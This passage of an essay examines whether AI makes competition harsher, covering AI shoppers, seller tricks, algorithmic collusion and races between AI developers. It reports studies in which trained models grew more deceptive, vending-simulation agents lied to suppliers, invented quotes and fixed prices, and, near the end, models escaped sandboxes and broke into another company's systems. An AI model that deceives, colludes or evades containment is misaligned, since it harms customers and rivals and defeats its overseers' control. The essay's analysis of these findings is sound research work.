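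Some sellers of computer parts already faced an elasticity of about −25 in 2000. They found most of their customers through Pricewatch, a website that listed offers from cheapest to most expensive. *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009) matched a year of hourly prices from the site with the sales of one retailer. For the retailer's cheapest memory modules, the elasticity ranged from −17 to −33, depending on the type. For one type, falling from first to seventh place on the list cut sales by 83 per cent. The modules cost about $63, and on average the twelfth cheapest offer was less than $7 above the cheapest.

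A simple sorted list was enough to produce the effect that AI Impacts describes. But the retailer's margins averaged about 12 per cent, while the formula predicts 3 to 6 per cent from the elasticity. Ellison and Ellison attribute the difference to obfuscation, the tricks that sellers used to make their offers harder to compare.

Some sellers listed a memory module at $1 and added $40 for shipping at checkout. Pricewatch then capped the basic shipping fee at $11, and one company warned that orders with basic shipping might take two weeks to arrive. Other sellers offered no warranty or charged 20 per cent of the price to accept a return. A few hid the advertised price so well that the researchers never found it.

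The most popular trick was to advertise a poor product and then persuade visitors to buy a better one. The retailer earned little or nothing on its cheapest modules, but 16 to 27 per cent on the better ones. When the cheap module fell from first to seventh place, the drop halved sales of the best one, which suggests that the cheap module attracted the customers. A seller who advertised a decent module on fair terms would have appeared below dozens of cheaper offers.

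Quality suffered as a result. Ellison and Ellison heard that most modules at the top of the list were much more likely to have problems than others that sometimes cost only $1 or $2 more wholesale. The cheapest processors came without a fan. An experienced installer could attach one in less than a minute, but a novice might ruin a $200 chip.

Better comparison therefore made sellers compete much harder on the price the site could sort, and gave them a reason to cut or conceal everything else. They kept some slack only by keeping shoppers badly informed. The study covers one retailer in an unusual market and does not cover how the sellers treated their staff, so it tests only the first half of AI Impacts' example. An AI shopper might be harder to fool, because it could read every warranty and add up every fee. If so, sellers would lose the slack that obfuscation gave them.

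### What AI shoppers choose

So far, AI shoppers do not reliably pick the cheapest offer. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025) built a mock online shop and asked AI models to choose one of eight products. They randomly varied the products' prices, ratings, labels and positions on the page. The three main models, Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had price elasticities between −1.6 and −2.2, similar to those of human shoppers choosing between brands. With buyers like these, a firm that charged 6 per cent more to keep human approval would lose only about a tenth of its sales.

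Some of this is reasonable, since a slightly more expensive product may be better. But the models also made mistakes when the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest product about 9 per cent of the time. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it in more than 63 per cent of trials when the discount was 1 per cent.

Position on the page often affected the models' choices more than price did. A seller that moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales when the buyer was Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but could charge only about 17 per cent more when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced its effect, though they became much more sensitive to price when told to prioritise it.

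*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found something similar with real offers from Amazon sellers. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model, chose the cheapest seller 48.4 per cent of the time without guidance and 70 per cent when told to prioritise price. Shoppers can easily add such an instruction, so tests without one may understate how harsh AI buyers could become.

Searching a whole market is harder than choosing from one page. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents ordered restaurant meals or hired contractors through other agents that represented the businesses. The buying agents had to meet all of a customer's requirements at the lowest price. When given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

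When the agents had to search for themselves, they made worse choices from longer lists of results. With 100 results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 per cent for GPT-4o and by 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. All the models also favoured the first proposal they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. In such a market, a business whose manager checked each offer before sending it could lose the sale even with the lowest price.

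Sellers can exploit these habits, as they did on Pricewatch. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave AI models a choice between two matched products and added a sentence to one of them, such as a claim that it was a best-seller. They then raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. With six of the added sentences, the models chose the product at least 95 per cent of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. One of the most effective sentences said that nine out of ten buyers kept the product, while the rival's listing said, equivalently, that one in ten returned it.

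A sentence takes almost no effort to write, so rivals can quickly copy one that works. Buecheler and colleagues cite research on web pages written to make AI search assistants promote one seller and discredit its competitors. In that research, the assistants recommended every product less often as such pages multiplied. The sellers were in a prisoner's dilemma, like the growers who used pesticides.

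The platform that runs the market could also take the sellers' spare profit. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a market in which a product's position on the page affects an AI buyer's choice about eight to ten times as much as ordinary differences in quality and price. The paper bases this assumption on earlier tests of AI shoppers. If it were true, sellers would have little reason to undercut one another but would pay the platform heavily for a place at the top of the page.

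None of these experiments shows that AI buyers make sellers compete harder on price than human shoppers do. But most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and in the tests by Allouah and colleagues, newer models missed the cheapest product less often than older ones did, so AI buyers may eventually become as sensitive to price as Pricewatch's customers were.

### Training a model to win customers

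AI Impacts also imagines growers who use AI to find pesticides whose harms are hard to trace. A firm might not have to look for such methods, because an AI system trained to win customers might learn to mislead them.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025; later published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026) tested this idea with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for real products. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different life stories, who commented on both pitches and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

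They did the same with campaign messages for simulated voters and posts about news stories for simulated social media users. This resembles the selection that Hendrycks describes, because the audience chooses which messages the model learns from. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories and used GPT-4o to detect misleading or harmful content.

"Moloch's Bargain: Emergent Misalignment When LLMs Compete for Audiences" reports in its summary that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. A 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more.

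The gains are percentage points above an even split in a contest with the untrained model, so a 6.3 per cent increase in sales means that customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3 per cent of the time. The rises in deception are relative to the untrained model's rate of misleading people, which was fairly low. The summary pairs results from different training runs. For example, the gain in vote share came from Llama, while the 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation came from Qwen. The table below shows both the gain and the change in misleading messages for each of six of the runs.

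| Task and model | Trained on | Gain (points) | Misleading before | Misleading after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Choices and comments | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Sales, Qwen | Choices only | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57% |
| Elections, Llama | Choices and comments | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Elections, Qwen | Choices only | 2.4 | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22% |
| Social media, Qwen | Choices and comments | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
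| Social media, Llama | Choices and comments | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more misleading pitches for 1,024 products. The 189 per cent rise in disinformation is more serious, amounting to about 32 more false posts for 1,024 news stories. Some of the falsehoods were small. One pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

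Success and dishonesty also did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading even though they won almost no extra customers, while Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Training may therefore change a model's honesty for reasons unrelated to what the audience rewards. Researchers could check this by training another copy of each model on messages picked at random.

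El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misleading sales pitches rose again, by 18 per cent on average. In campaign messages, populist language also rose again, but disinformation did not rise on average, so the earlier rise in disinformation depends on how the researchers describe the voters.

Simulated customers predicted what real people would find persuasive. People shown pairs of product descriptions preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). But this does not show that deception would be profitable in a real shop, where customers can return a product and leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real people might know more than simulated ones and punish invented claims.

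The models became more misleading even though they were instructed to be truthful. A company that trained its sales system this way could therefore become less honest without any manager deciding that it should. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's election material when they tried to train a model on it, but they report no comparable limits on training for sales or social media.

### AI models that run a business

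Other tests put an AI model in charge of a whole simulated business. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), the model runs a vending machine, which means researching products, emailing suppliers, setting prices and keeping the machine stocked. A second version of *Vending-Bench* lasts a simulated year, according to *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of the same kind. The second version also has an "Arena", where several models compete, each running one machine.

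Futurism reported that in the second version, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the Arena, Claude formed a cartel with its competitors to fix prices.

Andon Labs, which runs the Vending-Bench tests, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that three earlier Claude models had used deception and sought power over others to make more money. It found no such conduct by Opus 4.8, which also formed fewer cartels but performed worse. A firm that chose its AI agent by profit alone would go back to one of the less honest models, as Hendrycks's argument predicts.

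The comparison is only suggestive. Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a separate test, so its better conduct may not be why it made less profit. *AutoVend* points out that final results alone show little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

Some of the old tactics then returned. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a lower quote from a competing distributor. The model also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 also invented quotes, and it paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs.

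Capable models can evidently find dishonest tactics when their goal is to make as much money as possible. A real company would have to worry about fines, lawsuits and suppliers who discovered the lies. The tests do not measure how often companies would give an AI agent such a goal, or how closely they would watch it.

### How pricing programs can keep prices high

Unlike AI Impacts' example, the cartels reduce competitive pressure, because the firms agree not to undercut one another. But such agreements are hard to keep. In an Arena contest, three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026).

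Whether such a betrayal pays depends on how quickly the others respond. Suppose two sellers share 100 customers a day. At $2.15, each earns $32.50 a day. If one charges $2.14 and takes every customer, it earns $64 that day. The next day its rival starts a price war, the price falls to $1.60, and each earns $5 a day. The cheat gained $31.50 but loses $27.50 each day of the war, so cheating loses money if the war lasts two days or more.

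If the rival took a week to notice, the cheating firm would gain about $220, and the price war would have to last nine days. Software that constantly checks rivals' prices therefore makes it easier to keep prices high.

Economists call it algorithmic collusion when pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement between their owners. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed how simple programs can learn to do this in a simulated market. Each program started by trying prices at random. For each set of prices from the last round, it kept a score for every price it could charge next, and it updated the score of the price it chose according to the profits that followed. Over time, it increasingly chose the price with the best score.

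The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds, so a real firm would probably have to train its program in a simulation first.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in simulated markets. The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Apparently harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. The models seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid starting a price war.

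The best evidence from real firms comes from German petrol stations, which have been able to buy pricing software easily since 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations with no local competitor did not earn higher margins after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted it, but rose by 28 per cent if both did.

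If the software had only helped stations predict demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. Weaker competition explains the pattern better, although the researchers could have misjudged which stations had adopted the software.

Language models in the vending tests often colluded but sometimes broke their agreements. Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, OpenAI's model broke two, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke one. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 at one point identified price fixing as a possible breach of American competition law but later moved towards similar schemes.

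Collusion gives firms extra profit at their customers' expense. The two drink sellers could spend some of their extra $27.50 a day on better wages or safer products, but nothing makes them do so. Dewatripont and Tirole's main result implies that weaker competition would not improve the sellers' conduct, whereas in Thanassoulis's model a higher profit on each sale would reduce cheating.

### Whether AI leaves fewer competitors

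AI could also weaken competition by helping large firms grow at the expense of small ones. Suppose an AI system costs $10 million a year to build and maintain, regardless of how much a firm sells. That adds $1 to the cost of each unit for a firm that sells 10 million units a year, and $10 for a firm that sells one million. The small firm avoids this disadvantage if it can rent an equally good system and pay only for what it uses.

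*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) used workers' CVs to estimate how much American firms had invested in AI. Firms that invested more grew faster, and this growth was mainly among larger firms. Industries that invested more also became more concentrated. The data predate today's language models, which are much easier for small firms to rent, so the pattern may not continue.

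AI shoppers could have a similar effect. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, the models never bought some brands of stapler. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for the other two models. If most people used the same shopping agent, the products it chose most often could take over much of the market.

That position might not last, because an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted sales between products even though the products had not changed. A large firm might therefore face little pressure from rivals but still have to please whichever company supplies the shopping agents.

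AI Impacts suggests that AI might also calm competition by making it clearer who will win. Each side in an arms race tries harder when the outcome is uncertain, so better information could persuade the side that is behind to stop. The same might apply to the ruinous ride-hailing contests that Mowshowitz describes, though the winner would then have one fewer rival.

### Where the pressure is likely to rise

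AI is most likely to make competition harsher where many sellers offer nearly identical goods and buyers care mainly about price. Pricewatch is good evidence for this, but AI shoppers would have to search more reliably than they did in 2025 to have the same effect. Where quality is hard to check, AI may push firms to compete through misleading claims, though most of the evidence comes from simulations. Where two or three sellers can watch one another's prices, pricing software is more likely to reduce competition, as it seems to have done at German petrol stations.

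Weaker competition would not necessarily keep people in charge of firms. A colluding wholesaler could afford to pay 6 a unit for a manager's approval, but would still save the 6 by doing without it. Collusion would, however, let an owner who wanted to keep the manager do so and stay in business.

The most useful measurement would be how many sales a firm loses when it alone raises its price, and how that changes as AI agents do more of the buying. An online marketplace could introduce shopping agents in randomly chosen product categories and keep them out of others for a year or two. Researchers could then compare sellers' profit margins, wages and closures in the two groups, and how often customers returned goods.

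If margins fell and the better employers lost business or closed, AI Impacts' example would be right for those markets. If margins held up but customers returned more goods, sellers would probably have found new ways to hide poor quality. If margins rose, researchers would need to check whether the sellers were using pricing software and whether any of the extra money reached their workers.

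## Whether AI developers cut safety to keep up with rivals

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also compete with one another. A developer can use its computing power and researchers to make its next model more capable or to make it safer, and longer testing delays the model's release. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on insuring frontier AI, adds that a start-up can lose its investors if it fails to gain on competitors or to grow as fast as it promised. Even a company with a very high valuation may therefore feel that its survival is at stake.

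This race differs from the growers' switch to a dangerous pesticide because a bad enough accident would ruin every developer, whoever caused it. That gives developers a selfish reason for restraint, but they also have a reason to rush, since the winner might take most of a very large prize.

### A small model of a race

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Each of n firms picks a speed between 0 and 1. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total speed. Because it gains speed by skipping tests, a winner that picked speed a has a product that fails disastrously with probability a. Only a safe win pays, and it is worth 1. If A is the total speed of all the firms, a firm expects to earn:

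(a / A) × (1 − a)

Suppose two firms both pick 0.10. Each wins half the time and 90 per cent of its wins are safe, so each expects 0.45. If one firm moves to 0.23, its chance of winning rises to 70 per cent. It now expects 0.54, and its rival's expectation falls to 0.27. The rival's best reply is 0.30, the first firm answers with about 0.33, and there they stop, because neither can gain by changing again. For any number of firms, the stopping point is:

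a = (n − 1) / (2n − 1)

| Firms | Chance of disaster | Each firm expects | Each would expect if all went very slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.05 | 0.10 |

All the firms would gain by slowing down together, but a firm that slowed to a crawl alone would almost certainly lose.

These firms mind a disaster no more than they mind losing. Suppose instead that a disaster costs every firm L times the value of the prize, whoever causes it. The stopping point becomes:

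a = (n − 1) / (2n − 1 + nL)

If L is 10, the chance of disaster falls to 4.3 per cent with two firms and 5.7 per cent with three. The firms' fear of ruin removes most of the danger, but they would still do better to agree on a lower speed.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this fear does not affect a firm's decision at all. A firm usually has good reason to delay a risky, irreversible investment. But delay does not protect it from a rival's mistake that would ruin both firms, so each may as well go first. The argument holds if a disaster is equally likely whatever one firm does. If a firm's restraint lowers the total risk, as it does in the illustration, the firm still has some reason to be careful.

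### What developers know about one another

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race to build the first AI depends on what the competitors know. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it does not care which team wins safely.

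If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses:

s = µ / (en)

If the calculated safety level is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous. A higher µ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, makes it safer, because skill then decides the winner and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

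The danger rises when the teams learn how far ahead or behind they are. Suppose they all know that the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could choose 0.29 and overtake. The leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2, where the runner-up could catch up only by dropping every precaution and would gain nothing by doing so. The result is an 80 per cent chance of disaster. A team that knew nothing about the teams' positions would have less reason to cut safety so much, because it could not tell that the race was close.

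The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The last row is an exception. When capability matters little and enmity is low, it is safer for teams to know one another's capabilities than to know only their own. A weak team takes large risks if it knows only its own capability, but it doesn't need to if it knows it is well ahead of an even weaker team.

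Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model states racing to use a dangerous military technology. They too find that information can increase or reduce competition, and that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in the race.

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once and cannot react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time and see what the other has done. In this model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger begins when the more capable firm's AI advances beyond it. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

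When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing makes no sense even for a firm that expects its rival to race, and the firms can settle at the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last. A firm that expects its rival to hold back does best to hold back too, so the choice is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

The more profit firms would give up by slowing down together, the higher the risk of disaster must be to make it worthwhile. Suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow by 6 per cent a year, and safety research moves at half their top speed. Keeping to the pace of safety research would cost them 3 percentage points of growth a year. They would be better off slowing down together only if the effective risk of disaster from racing were above 3 per cent a year.

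Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest capabilities for a time, because a firm that stops holding back can build a longer lead before its rival responds. The drink sellers' cartel had the same weakness. This finding favours openness, whereas Armstrong's seems to favour secrecy, but the two concern different kinds of knowledge. Learning that a rival is close behind gives a leader a reason to cut safety, while being able to check that the rival has not sped up gives it less reason to.

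Sharing the prize is another way to reduce the danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends Armstrong's model and finds that firms that agree to share before anyone is clearly ahead can sometimes reach full safety and all expect to earn more. For example, if two teams know nothing about their capabilities, and µ and enmity are both 1, they choose a safety level of 0.5 and each expects a quarter of the prize. If the winner had to give the loser a third of the prize, both would choose full safety and each would expect half.

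### Whether more developers make the race more dangerous

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, when more firms share the same total resources, they collectively put more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they can no longer expect to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda explains why in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*: a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

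Something similar happens in the illustration when the loss from a disaster is ten times the value of the prize. With two firms, each expects to gain 0.04 of the prize's value. With three, each expects to lose 0.26 and would prefer that nobody raced. But a firm that withdrew would expect to lose 0.43, because its two rivals would still create a 4.3 per cent risk of ruining everyone and it would have no chance of winning the prize.

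Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes gain from a believable commitment to go slower, because its rivals then slow down too. In their illustration with two firms and no extra loss from disaster, if one firm binds itself to a speed of 0.28 instead of 0.33, the other's best reply is 0.32. The chance of disaster falls from 33 to 30 per cent, and the committed firm's expected payoff rises from 0.333 to 0.337. Its rival's rises more, to 0.36. If the first firm had bound itself to 0.10, its expected payoff would have been only 0.27. A firm in this position therefore has a reason to promise only a little restraint, and the promise has to be binding because the firm would do slightly better by breaking it.

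Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In that model, the least restrained product determines the risk for everyone. A firm that is more careful than its rivals therefore gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. As a result, all firms end up with the same restrictions, and the firm that most wants to win determines how loose they are.

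Adding a second firm creates the danger, but further firms can reduce it, because each firm then has a smaller chance of winning and a slightly more powerful product is less likely to change who wins. Two rivals are the worst case when firms value winning less than they fear a catastrophe. But an additional firm helps only if it is no more reckless than those already in the race. Results differ because the assumptions differ, and economists have not established which assumptions fit AI development better.

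*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one rule bound them all to the speed that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

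The labs differ from the industry as a whole in how much safety they demand in return for another month's delay. Under a common rule, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard (for small risks, roughly the chance of catastrophe) by 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for getting the profits later. A competing lab demands about 8.3 points:

- 0.25 points for the later profits, as under the common rule.
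- 0.5 points because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.
- 7.5 points because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

If every lab raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent, partly because the labs would also race faster. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would set if they coordinated. In practice, though, labs would publish late and keep some work private, and what they did publish would help foreign rivals.

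These figures illustrate how the pressure could work rather than estimate its strength. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then sets the strength of the contest so that the model produces an 18-month race. The coordinated labs would use only 0.06 per cent of their computing power to make models more capable, which is hard to imagine in practice. The calculation also leaves out foreign competitors and the benefits that customers would lose by waiting.

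### Experiments with people and AI models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played the role of companies in two-player races. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. Races lasted nine rounds on average, and the player in front at the end won 100 points. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

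Players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe even in the group with the highest risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 points each, and two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7 each. But a player who chose Unsafe once, against a rival who never did, would expect about 99.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. Neither prediction held. In a later, exploratory analysis, the clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. When two players were level, a player who had just played Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe.

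The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both players had just chosen Safe, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competition between states and finds that a weak competitor that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

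Every participant also faced a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much less often people would have chosen Unsafe without one. And a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

Researchers have also had AI models play these races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested seven models and found that a model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff. Giving the models correct arithmetic could change their later choices under the same rules. These errors make the models' play poor evidence of what a company would do.

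### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Some developers' safety rules take competition into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

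In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

These clauses are good evidence that developers consider their rivals when deciding what to promise. They are weaker evidence about how developers act, because a company may never use the exception it has given itself. It may also exaggerate the pressure from rivals to excuse something it wanted to do anyway.

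Developers also slowed down several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic announced that month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

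According to The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026), OpenAI paused training again in September after a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet and contact an outside chatbot. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI can now stop any model within 35 seconds, and it requires an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent.

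Days before training resumed, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said OpenAI had made the more expensive decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given.

Anthropic then delayed a model, although no incident had forced it to. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put off pretraining the next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up some of the lost time.

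These decisions count against the simplest version of the argument, in which competition prevents developers from slowing down at all. But OpenAI's pauses followed security failures that could have led to lawsuits and lost customers, so it had commercial reasons to stop. The pauses were also short, and its business continued. In early December, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that the company was offering its Astra models to more developers and businesses.

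Anthropic could also withstand the delay more easily than most companies because it had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public 11 days before the announcement.

A short delay may also barely reduce a lab's chance of winning a race, even if a long delay would reduce it severely. In Gan's model, each month that a lab falls behind raises a rival's odds against it by about 8 per cent. If one of three equal labs lost six weeks, its chance of winning would fall only from 33 to 31 per cent. If it alone took 69 months instead of 18, its chance would fall to about 1 per cent. The pauses of 2026 therefore show that developers have some room for caution, but they are weak evidence about whether one could stop for years and remain competitive.

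### Whether developers are trapped or willing

Developers might also go ahead because they think the risk is low or the benefits are large. AI could bring new medicines and great wealth, and the people who run these companies would share in those gains as well as the dangers. On this view, developers disagree with their critics about facts and values, and would do much the same without rivals. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the popular explanation that companies keep building only because they are in an arms race.

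Gan's thresholds help to show how the two explanations differ. A developer who thinks a month's delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would go ahead even without rivals. One who thinks it would lower the chance by 2 points would wait if the others did but race if they did not, so only this developer is trapped by competition. At 10 points, a developer would wait even when competing. The exact thresholds depend on Gan's assumptions, but whether competition traps a developer always depends on what it believes delay would achieve. Delay would achieve nothing unless someone used the extra time to learn how to make AI safer.

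Anthropic's condition about a significant lead is better explained by the trap than by simple optimism, because a company that thought the risk was negligible would have no reason to make its pauses depend on how far ahead it was. Developers' public requests for rules that bind everyone also suggest the trap. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that firms can want such rules because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. But rules can also protect established companies from newcomers, so these requests are not strong evidence.

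OpenAI's pauses fit either explanation. A developer whose agents broke into another company might stop because it had thought the risk was low and learned otherwise, or because it had always been worried and now had a reason that investors and staff would accept.

Each explanation may be true of different companies. A developer that thinks the risk is small and races puts pressure on those that think the risk is large. Persuading that developer that the risk is large would then do more good than reassuring the others. Even a developer with no rivals might take risks that the public would reject, because it would receive much of the profit while other people bore most of the harm.

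The most direct evidence would be what developers privately believed before each major decision. A company could record its estimates of the risk and of how much a three-month delay would reduce it, then give both to an outside body to publish years later. A decision to go ahead would be better explained by competition if the company had estimated that a delay would greatly reduce the risk, and by optimism if its estimates were low and did not change when rivals appeared.

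Researchers could also check whether developers test their models for less time when a rival is about to release one. They would have to compare models of similar ability, since a more dangerous model needs more testing anyway. Unexpected events at a rival would be especially useful, such as OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which suddenly gave its competitors more time. If they used that time for further tests, that would suggest they had been cutting safety to keep up. If they kept to their schedules, the pressure was probably weaker than they claimed, or they were worried about other rivals.

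A binding contract would test whether developers mean it when they say they want to slow down. Each would agree to delay its next model by six months, but only if all its main rivals signed and inspectors could check that they complied. A developer that wanted to slow down but feared falling behind would have good reason to sign, while one that thought the risk was low would refuse to give up six months of profit. The contract could bind only the largest companies and leave smaller ones free to catch up, so that no developer would sign just to keep newcomers out.

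## Whether the harm could become existential

A developer that rushes out an unsafe model, or a firm whose AI agent learns to cheat, may do a great deal of damage. That damage is existential only if humanity goes extinct or can never recover what it has lost. AI Impacts questions whether competition would cause harm that severe. It knows of no precedent, and it thinks AI might ease destructive competition as much as worsen it.

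### How much the past proves

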